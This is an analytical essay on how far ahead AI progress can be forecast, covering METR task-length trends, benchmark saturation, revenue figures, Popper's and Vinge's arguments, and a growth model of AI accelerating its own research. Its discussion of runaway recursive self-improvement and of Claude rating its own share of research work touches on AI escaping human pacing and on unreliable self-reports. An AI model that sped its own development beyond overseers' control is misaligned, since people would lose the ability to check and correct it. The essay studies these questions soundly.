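*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal units. This is a good reason to distrust claims that ability itself is growing exponentially. It is less of a problem for forecasts of task length, since a forecast of twelve hours can be right or wrong even if each extra hour doesn't represent an equal gain in ability.

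The slope of METR's time horizon trend appears more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those human times could shift all the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given task length could therefore be off by more than one doubling time, even if the slope is right.

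### When models outgrow the test

The measurements are least reliable for the newest models, which matter most for forecasts. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours, the range in which most of 2025's progress occurred. METR's revision raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

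In March, METR (2026) examined how much its analysis choices affect the results. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's task length from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its task length fell to 9 hours, even though the change raised its success rate. A few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer length when there are few long tasks to constrain it.

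METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The trend may therefore continue without reliable measurements to confirm it. Longer tasks would help, but they may not extend the same trend. METR (2026) writes in its notes on the measure's limitations that most months-long human work requires collaboration, while every task in its set is self-contained. It adds that different reasonable choices of task could produce quite different trends.

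### Broad indices and real work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids part of this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so new tests can replace old ones that become too easy. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A straight line through those two models reaches about 171 in early October 2026. GPT-6 Astra led that autumn with 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The line was therefore 5 points too high, while a forecast of no change from GPT-5 would have been 16 points too low. A trend based on two models is crude, but the index kept rising at roughly the same pace for another 14 months.

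An index can hide differences between its parts. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. Epoch AI also found a speedup in progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics but none on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That measure had only about a year of earlier data, so a speedup would have been hard to detect. Reinforcement learning suits programming and mathematics because computers can check the answers.

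The price of a given level of performance has fallen even faster. Stewart reports a drop of about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as DNA sequencing, one of the fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. Three years of data are too few to show whether the pattern they found between speed of improvement and noise holds this far outside their sample, but if it does, a typical yearly shock would change the price by a factor of about seven.

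Progress on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use inside their companies. Naam converted Epoch AI's index into a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. The equivalent figures from company data were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, so the test-based estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compared the same models, the test-based estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long.

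Part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's software as the people who maintained it. If the companies timed employees who knew the code, their figures would be much shorter for the same work. Impossible tasks could also contribute, because no model can reach 80% success at any task length if more than a fifth of requests are unclear or can't be done.

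More important for forecasting, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Forecasters could convert a trend in test results into a trend in useful work if the gap between the two were constant, but not if it were widening, and four months of data from one company cannot settle which it is. High test scores also do not guarantee that a model can work at an employee's level. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that top its index.

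### Why single benchmarks are hard to time

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped path. They stay near zero while almost every problem is too hard, rise quickly through the middle, and flatten as few problems remain. A simple version multiplies the odds of success (solved problems divided by unsolved ones) by a fixed amount each year. Suppose two forecasters start from a score of 2%, and one expects the odds to grow 7-fold a year while the other expects 33-fold:

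| Years ahead | Slower forecast | Faster forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 40% | 28 |
| 2 | 50% | 96% | 46 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 99.9% | 12 |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 2 |

The two forecasters disagree most two years ahead and hardly at all after four, when both expect the benchmark to be saturated. Errors in benchmark forecasts can therefore shrink at long lead times even if the forecasters have no particular foresight.

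FrontierMath shows how difficult it is to predict scores in the middle of a benchmark's range. Scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. If the odds of a correct answer kept growing at that rate, the score would reach about 90% in September 2026, close to the 94% that Todd reports. Starting from o3's 24%, only weeks after the 2%, the same method gives about 55%.

A benchmark can also become a worse measure of ability over time. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores without any gain in ability. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which keeps scores below 100% however good the models get. A forecaster who predicted the trend in ability correctly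 could therefore still predict a score that was too high or too low.

Even before that, progress looked faster on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks. When Kwa and colleagues converted the benchmark's scores into task lengths, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier SWE-bench problems were too short.

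### Discoveries

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026). In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

The forecasts in the last section were about kinds of results, not these particular problems. Even so, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals a decade or more later than it did.

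The total number of discoveries may be easier to forecast than any one of them. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems in a given year. If the chances are independent, a forecaster can expect about five solutions, and the chance of none is only 0.6%. Yet a forecast that any particular problem won't be solved that year is right 95% of the time. In practice, the chances are probably not independent, because a better model raises all of them together. And in 2016 or 2022, nobody knew when the yearly chance would rise from almost nothing to about 5%, so forecasting the total would have presented the same problem as forecasting scores on a benchmark where they are still near zero.

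### Revenue, use and jobs

AI companies' revenue has so far grown quickly and steadily. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew at a rate of 4.8-fold a year in 2025. If that rate had continued, it would have reached about $100 billion by early October 2026. Stewart puts Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion that month, a total of $105 billion even without xAI.

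That accuracy depends on which figure for OpenAI is right. In September, news reports widely put its annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) put it at about $50 billion. According to Axios's sources, the higher figure had been adjusted to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for OpenAI's models and the cloud company keeps $20, OpenAI's revenue is $100 if the sale is counted in full and $80 if only OpenAI's share is counted. Annualized revenue also depends on the period used. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $10 billion by four gives $40 billion, while multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve gives more if the company is growing.

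Using the $70 billion figure raises the two companies' total from $105 billion to $135 billion, so the $100 billion forecast is a quarter too low rather than nearly right. The choice of definition therefore matters more than the error in the trend. A revenue forecast is usable only if it specifies how partner sales are counted and which months are covered. The steady growth may also be ending. Fortune (December 2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...*, relayed a report that OpenAI's figure had stayed at roughly $50 billion for two months.

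Measures of AI use have shorter records. Stewart reports that near-daily AI use more than doubled and that AI's share of work tasks slightly exceeded the expert panel's forecast for 2025. Such measures depend heavily on what counts as use, since asking a chatbot one question and giving it a week's work can both qualify.

Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on total employment, but a forecast of "no change" would have been right too, so they showed no skill beyond that baseline. Testing their skill would require a year in which employment departs from its usual path and a way to tell how much of the change came from AI. Interest rates, trade and ordinary recessions also affect employment, and quarterly economic growth is itself predictable only about two quarters ahead.

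### Judging from abilities or from resources

All these trends are limited to things AI can already do to some extent. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) contrasts two ways to forecast AI progress. One is to extrapolate from AI's present abilities. The other is to estimate what resources a task should require, such as computing power, data and a way to check the results, and when developers will have them. Erdil thinks the first is often better for tasks that AI already does passably, and that the second is much better for tasks it can't yet do.

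The case against relying on present abilities is mostly historical. Erdil reproduces a 2016 list of what AI could do that included no programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, though all of these mattered by 2025. Erdil also criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over the ten years to 2034. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could automate about 20% of work tasks and 23% of those are worth automating, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying that share by a productivity gain of about 18% gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of 2024's AI but not for systems that learn new kinds of work.

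The weak point of the resource method is that it requires an estimate of how much computation is enough for human-level AI. Erdil starts from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Leading AI systems passed 10²⁴ operations of training compute around 2023 without matching people at everything, so Erdil infers that they still lack good enough learning algorithms. Evolution produced such an algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations. If AI developers have used up to 10³⁰ so far, 15 factors of ten remain. Erdil expects total compute to grow by three of those factors by 2030, and assumes that success is equally likely to come in any of the 15. That gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he halves to 10% to allow for errors in the model.

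The result depends heavily on the equal chances and the very high ceiling, and neither can be checked against past data. Erdil also notes that developers could make up for worse algorithms with more computing power, which would raise the chance by an unknown amount. The method did rank some tasks correctly by difficulty, though it gave no dates. In March 2025, Erdil argued that scientific reasoning would prove easier for AI than perception and movement, and by late 2026 AI was proving famous theorems while household robots remained behind schedule.

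### Tests so far

In the table, "none yet" means that no forecast has reached its target date in a form that can be tested fairly. The results for task length, the index, FrontierMath and revenue are hindcasts, and each covers a single recent period.

| Quantity | Longest lead time tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 years | 2018 trend too high by a factor of several thousand |
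| AI chip supply and spending | None yet | Orders and building plans give partial information for two or three years |
| Electricity for AI | None yet | A 10-year forecast for all digital technology was far too high |
| Training loss | Months, with 10,000 times more compute | Accurate for one model design |
| Task length, 50% success | 11 months | Long-run trend too low by a factor of 3.8; "no change" by 12 |
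| Task length, 80% success | 14 months | Long-run trend too low by a factor of about 3 |
| Epoch AI's index | 14 months | Trend 5 points too high; "no change" 16 too low |
| Price of fixed performance | None yet | Three years of data |
| FrontierMath | 9 months | 55% or 90%, depending on the starting score; outcome 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 1 year | Median human forecast 7 points too high |
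| Theorems fit for top journals | 10 years | Median date 40 years too late |
| AI company revenue | 9 months | Trend 5% too low, or 26% with partner sales in full |
| Share of work tasks using AI | Less than 1 year | Median forecast of 4%; outcome 5.7% |
| Effect on employment | About 1 year | Little effect, as "no change" implied; forecasts for 2030 still open |
| Effect on economic output | None yet | Acemoglu's ten-year estimate comes due in 2034 |

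## Does rapid change make long-range AI forecasts worthless?

Rapid change alone does not make long-range AI forecasts worthless. Faster improvement makes forecasts of how capable AI will be on a given date less precise, but it makes forecasts of when AI will reach a given level more precise. A better reason for doubt is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. This feedback could be too weak to notice in a year of data and still shift major milestones by several years, and nobody has reliably measured its strength.

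### Who holds the view

Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* describes AI as evolving too quickly for anyone to fully understand what comes next, and calls the long-term effects "deeply unpredictable". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a narrower claim in *When AI builds itself*, saying it cannot predict what fully automated AI development would mean for most people's daily lives.

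Others stress how little anyone knows but still make forecasts. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that the answers will come too late, yet puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, makes a forecast with a very wide range. Carlini would not have been surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they had improved only in ordinary ways after five.

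Four separate arguments could justify pessimism about long-range AI forecasts: nobody can know future discoveries in advance, machine intelligence will make what comes after it unpredictable, AI that improves AI will make progress depart from past trends, and forecasts change what people do.

### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict this growth by scientific methods, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results.

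This applies to AI. All the leading language models use a network design called the Transformer, which a forecaster could not have described in detail in 2010 without inventing it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, gives the older example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not know what people would later learn about growing food.

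Popper himself limited the argument. He accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as the effect of an economic policy, and ruled out historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge influences the outcome. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* goes further and attacks the central step. Defining "future knowledge" as whatever we don't know now makes it unknowable now by definition, but doesn't establish how much of what people will know in 2050 is beyond prediction today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reports a related objection by Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible or unknowable.

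Forecasters can often predict an invention without knowing how it will work. Mises Wire mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century but had no idea how to build one. Extrapolating a trend requires even less knowledge. Someone who extends the falling cost of transistors doesn't need to know what the next chip will look like. Malthus could likewise have allowed for better farming without knowing which methods would improve it.

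Popper's argument therefore rules out detailed descriptions of future breakthroughs, but not estimates of total progress. Those estimates still assume that breakthroughs will be about as frequent and as important as before. Anthropic notes that ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, with mostly incremental work in between. If they arrive at random, once every five years on average, the chance of at least one is 18% over the next year, 45% over three years and 86% over ten. Forecasters can mostly ignore them when looking one year ahead, but not ten. There have been too few so far to show how much the next one will change.

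### Is there a wall at machine intelligence?

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argues in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that machines with greater-than-human intelligence would design still better machines, ever more quickly. He thought this would change how knowledge grows, and he compares the change to the rise of humans among the animals. He says that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, also describes the future becoming opaque once a human-level machine takes charge of its own development.

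Vinge nevertheless said that, because computer hardware had improved so steadily, he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. If he was wrong, he said, people would see hardware progress level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. He put the limit of prediction at this event and thought people could forecast a good deal about the years before it.

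However, it is hard to predict when the event will happen. Vinge quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that such a machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, and Vinge's own deadline of 2030 has not yet passed.

The wall also affects forecasts for any date that might lie beyond it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will exceed human intelligence by 2036. If it doesn't, the forecaster gives some event a 90% chance of happening by then. If it does, the forecaster has no idea and says 50%. The overall forecast is

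0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

If these probabilities are right, the expected Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%, which gives a skill of 0.23 relative to guessing. Skill would have been 0.64 if there were no chance of reaching the wall. The wall therefore removes much of the forecaster's skill at this lead time, and more as the chance of having passed it grows.

Assigning 50% to every forecast about life after superhuman AI may also overstate the uncertainty. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring an election forward from the date a constitution sets. Vinge expected the change to sweep away human rules, which might include the constitution. Nothing observed so far settles this disagreement, so these forecasts depend mostly on which view the forecaster accepts.

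### Does faster growth make forecasts worse?

The claim that AI changes *too fast* can be tested with arithmetic. According to Anthropic, the length of tasks that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Suppose the true doubling time over the next few years will be somewhere in that range. The table compares this with growth at half the speed:

| Doubling time | Level after three years | Time to rise a hundredfold |
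|---|---|---|
| 4 to 7 months | 35 to 512 times today's | 27 to 47 months |
| 8 to 14 months | 6 to 23 times today's | 53 to 93 months |

The growth rate is equally uncertain in both rows, since the longest doubling time in each is 1.75 times the shortest. But after three years, the highest possible level is about 15 times the lowest at the faster pace, compared with about four times at the slower pace. Dates, however, are less uncertain at the faster pace. A hundredfold rise takes 6.6 doublings, so the possible dates for reaching it span 20 months at the faster pace and 40 at the slower one.

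Whether fast growth is a problem therefore depends on what the forecast's user needs to know. A legislature that will next revise its AI law in three years needs to know how capable AI will be then, and faster growth makes that forecast less precise. An agency that must have safeguards ready before AI reaches a certain ability needs to know when that will happen. Faster growth narrows the range of possible dates but leaves the agency less time to prepare.

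As with the costs of fast-improving technologies, faster change doesn't make forecast errors larger relative to the change being forecast. At either pace, if growth turns out to be at the slow end of the range, a forecast of the middle of the range misses by three eighths as many doublings as a forecast of no change.

The speed argument is right that faster progress shortens the useful range of a forecast. A three-year forecast at the faster pace is as uncertain as a six-year forecast at the slower one, so a user who can tolerate only a certain error in the predicted level will reach that limit in half the time. This assumes that uncertainty about growth rises in proportion to growth itself, roughly as Farmer and Lafond found for yearly shocks to the cost of technologies.

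The calculation also assumes that the range of doubling times is right. METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 is below that range. At that pace, task length would be about 5,000 times today's after three years, ten times the top of the forecast range. It would rise a hundredfold in 19 months, about seven months before the earliest date in the table. An error in the doubling time therefore affects a forecast of the level far more than a forecast of the date.

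### What if AI speeds up its own development?

A trend forecast usually assumes a steady growth rate. If AI does the research that improves AI, the growth rate may itself depend on how good AI has become. A simple equation for this is

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here x is AI's ability as a multiple of today's, so it starts at 1. The initial growth rate is k, and e is the strength of the feedback. When e is zero, x grows exponentially. When e is positive, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the solution is

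x(t) = (1 − k·e·t)^(−1/e)

This becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·e). When e is negative, improvements get harder to find faster than AI can help with finding them, and growth gradually slows. The table sets k at 0.693 a year, which gives one doubling a year when there is no feedback:

| | e = −0.1 | e = 0 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 1 year | 1.95 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 2.11 |
| Level after 3 years | 6.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
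| Level after 5 years | 20 | 32 | 70 | 368 |
| Years to reach 1,000 times today's level | 14.4 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| Years until growth runs away | never | never | 14.4 | 7.2 |

After a year, the highest and lowest levels differ by only 8%, which is too little for any existing measure of AI ability to detect reliably. Yet the date at which AI reaches 1,000 times today's level differs by nine years, and raising e from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the time until runaway growth.

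Shortages of chips, electricity or useful experiments would make the equation fail before it reached infinity. But the dates for reaching 1,000 don't depend on the equation holding that far, and those dates are the problem for a long-range forecaster.

The best reply is that a forecaster can use several values of e and report the resulting wide range. The growth rate would also provide some warning, since after three years it would be 26% higher than at the start with e = 0.1 and 71% higher with e = 0.2. Strong feedback would bring the runaway sooner but would be easier to detect, and in this example about four years would remain between the warning and the runaway.

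More careful statistics can't fix one gap in this reply. Most of the record of AI progress comes from years when AI did little AI research, so it contains almost no information about e. A hindcast showing that a method worked from 2019 to 2024 therefore doesn't establish that it will work when AI does much of the research itself.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into types. Claude models then studied how staff carried out each type and rated how far AI had automated it. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less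 than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

A share of the work doesn't measure how fast research goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because staff also use Claude for most of the remaining work. Claude also did the rating, which is a reason for caution about the 26% figure.

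METR measured the speed directly and estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so insiders are also unsure of the estimate.

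Doubling the overall pace requires far more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate in three steps:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
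2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so extra labor helps less than proportionally. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, methods improve with the square root of labor, and the labor must increase four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough figure is now ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold gain, which is close, but such self-reports can be too high. When staff estimated a fourfold gain in March, Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

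Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic also gives a reason for doubt, because a second doubling of the pace would be much harder than the first. With equal contributions, going from twice the old pace to four times would require methods to improve seven times as fast as they originally did. That would take 49 times the original labor, compared with nine times for the first doubling, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI might still supply that much labor.

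To judge whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort had to grow to keep it improving. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year, and the number of researchers must grow by 50% a year to maintain that. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which is more than the 50% increase required, so the next doubling comes sooner. If the number of researchers had to grow by 150% a year instead, progress would slow down.

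Forethought finds that software has probably improved fast enough for the feedback to outweigh diminishing returns, though it considers fixed computing power a major obstacle. In the growth equation, e is the difference between these two effects, positive if the feedback is stronger and negative if diminishing returns are. Both are uncertain, and a modest error in either can change the sign of e.

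### What could slow it down?

The steps that don't get faster limit the speed of a whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process runs about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the 90% took no time at all, the whole process would run only ten times as fast.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a bottleneck. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined how much more research results from writing more code, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

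Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and had Claude models suggest the next step without seeing the rest of the session. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

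Shortages of chips, electricity and land for data centers could also slow AI progress (The National, 2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but predicts a smaller increase in overall progress because research has many potential bottlenecks.

However, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is compatible with slow code review, which can reduce a gain without eliminating it. The evidence favors some positive feedback at present but doesn't show how strong it will be after several more years of growth, so a careful forecaster should widen the range of dates, particularly towards earlier ones.

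### Is AI development chaotic?

Popper divided the world into clocks, which are orderly and predictable, and clouds, which are not, and he thought society was mostly cloud. McDonough takes this to mean that an economist might predict the effects of a policy over the next few years but not over ten or fifty.

Under the growth equation, a small difference in AI's starting level doesn't grow into a larger difference in timing, even when growth runs away, whereas small errors in a weather forecast grow until they ruin it. If two worlds are identical except that AI starts 10% ahead in one, then with one doubling a year, that world reaches every later level about seven weeks earlier. The lead is still about seven weeks after ten doublings, whether e is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. In a chaotic system, it could grow into months and then years, or turn into a delay.

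Fast growth is therefore not evidence of chaos. In this model, the uncertainty comes from not knowing e, so measuring today's AI more exactly would hardly help. Forecasters can reduce that uncertainty by watching how the growth rate changes. In weather forecasting, by contrast, errors will still grow in the next forecast however long meteorologists have observed the weather.

Real AI development involves more than one variable, and parts of it may well be chaotic. A single accident, court ruling or leadership dispute could decide which company leads or whether a government orders a pause. If a pause depended on such an event, overall AI progress would become uncertain, as well as details such as which company leads. Nobody has shown how often single events affect overall progress in this way.

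### Forecasts that change what people do

AI companies and governments read forecasts about AI and, unlike comets, can react to them. McDonough's example is Karl Marx, who may have helped to defeat his own prediction that capitalism would collapse by publishing an account that showed capitalists which weaknesses they needed to fix. Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict. Jordan (1963) writes in *Philosophy and Ideology* that Marx knew this too, and notes that beliefs can prepare the way for social change by moving people to act.

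In the fall of 2025, OpenAI announced the goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By its own measurements it met the goal, and it now aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is weak evidence of foresight, because OpenAI controlled the staff and computing power needed to meet the date it had set. Companies can also slow progress deliberately, and Anthropic expects its measures of AI-led research to change if they agree to do so, as its chief executive has urged.

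A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident would be 60% if nobody worried about it, but publishing a probability p makes people careful enough to lower the chance to 0.6 − 0.5p. A forecaster who publishes 60% is wrong, because the chance falls to 30%. A forecaster who takes the reaction into account can publish 40% and be right, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

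This stops working when people react abruptly once a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a government will ban a risky kind of AI if the published probability of an accident exceeds 30%. The chance of an accident is 50% without a ban and 5% with one. No published probability can then be correct, because any figure above 30% triggers the ban and lowers the true chance to 5%, while any figure of 30% or less leaves it at 50%.

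The forecaster can still publish both forecasts, a 50% chance of an accident without a ban and a 5% chance with one. Both together are more useful to the government than any single figure, because it can see how much the ban would reduce the risk. But only one of the two forecasts will ever be tested. If the government bans the technology and no accident follows, critics may call the 50% a false alarm, and nobody can prove them wrong from that case alone.

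Most AI forecasts have too little influence to have much effect on what they predict. A survey that asked people to guess the year's best score on a programming test, for example, is unlikely to have changed that score. But people often publish forecasts of catastrophe, mass unemployment or races between nations in order to change the outcome.

### What is a wide range worth?

A forecast that is no more accurate than a baseline can still lead to a better decision. Suppose an agency must buy a test for measuring AI systems over the next three years. A fixed test costs $1 million and works until task length reaches 50 times today's level. If that happens within the three years, the agency must pay another $4 million for an emergency replacement. An expandable test costs $2 million and works in either case.

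The agency's forecaster continues the trend and predicts 30 times today's level, so the forecast has no skill, meaning it is no more accurate than a continued trend. An agency that looked only at skill would buy the fixed test.

Now suppose the forecaster also gives a calibrated range, wide enough to include both 10 and 150, with a 30% chance of exceeding 50. The expected cost of the fixed test is then

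$1 million + 0.3 × $4 million = $2.2 million

The expandable test is cheaper, so the range changes the agency's choice and saves $200,000 on average, even though the central forecast is no more accurate than before. If the range had been too narrow and implied a 10% chance, the agency would have expected the fixed test to cost $1.4 million and wrongly chosen it.

If the expandable test costs $3 million instead, the agency should buy the fixed one, as it would have done without the range. The expandable test would be worth buying only if the chance of outgrowing the fixed one were above 50%. A forecaster's months of work to establish whether the chance is 20% or 40% would be worth nothing to this agency, because it should buy the fixed test either way.

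These savings depend on calibration, which can't be assumed. Lunsford and West's best economic models were reasonably well calibrated 25 years ahead, but AI forecasters have far less data.

Planners who distrust every probability can look for choices that work in any plausible future. O'Reilly's *What If* recommends this for AI, using an economic singularity and a normal technology as its two scenarios. By that standard, the expandable test looks good at $2 million, because the fixed one could end up costing $5 million. It would still look better at $4.9 million, even if the chance of outgrowing the fixed test were only 1%. The fixed test would then cost $1.04 million on average, so an agency that refused to use even a rough probability would pay almost five times that.

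## How could a predictability horizon for AI be estimated?

Researchers could estimate a predictability horizon for AI by asking people to forecast the same few quantities at several lead times, repeating this every year, and finding the longest lead time at which the forecasts beat a baseline chosen in advance. It is feasible to get a rough answer for one year ahead. AI's history is too short to get one for five or ten years ahead, and no known shortcut fully makes up for that.

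### Designing the study

The study needs a short list of quantities, each defined so precisely that two people would always agree on the outcome. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* explains that this is difficult even for hardware. The number of operations that a dollar buys depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and on whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Vaguer ideas are even harder to define, and one of Sempere's colleagues knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI.

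Every January, forecasters would give a range for each quantity one, two, three, five and ten years ahead. Because the list of quantities is the same at every lead time, easy long-range questions can't hide a loss of accuracy, as they did in niplav's pooled data. Asking for a value *on* a date, instead of whether something will happen *by* that date, also avoids the problem that an event becomes more likely as the period gets longer, which distorted the scores in Tetlock's 25-year test.

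The organizers must publish their baselines before the first forecast, including how many years of past data the trend baseline uses. For example, METR's task length was 12 hours in February 2026. A doubling time of 207 days gives about 41 hours a year later, and one of 89 days gives about 206. If a forecaster predicts 100 hours and the true figure is 60, the forecast beats the faster trend but loses to the slower one. Organizers who chose the baseline afterwards could therefore decide whether the forecaster beat it.

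METR's current tasks can't reliably measure any of these lengths, so the study also needs rules for tests that become too easy for the models. When a harder test replaces an old one, the organizers can run the same models on both and use the overlap to convert the scores, much as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index. If there is no replacement, they can record the outcome as "above the ceiling", which still counts against anyone who forecast a lower value. Sempere describes another safeguard, an index built from several overlapping questions, though it costs more and forecasters may find near-identical questions dull.

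Breitung and Knüppel's stepwise test, starting at one year, would then give the horizon. Fitting a curve and extending it is riskier. When niplav fitted one type of curve to each PredictionBook question separately, the average horizon came to about 10²¹ years.

### Fourteen years of history

The current era of AI began around 2012, when neural networks started winning image-recognition contests. That leaves room for few separate tests:

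| Lead time | Separate windows since 2012 | Chance of beating the baseline in all of them by luck | Year in which the fifth window ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 14 | 1 in 16,384 | 2017 |
| 3 years | 4 | 1 in 16 | 2027 |
| 5 years | 2 | 1 in 4 | 2037 |
| 10 years | 1 | 1 in 2 | 2062 |

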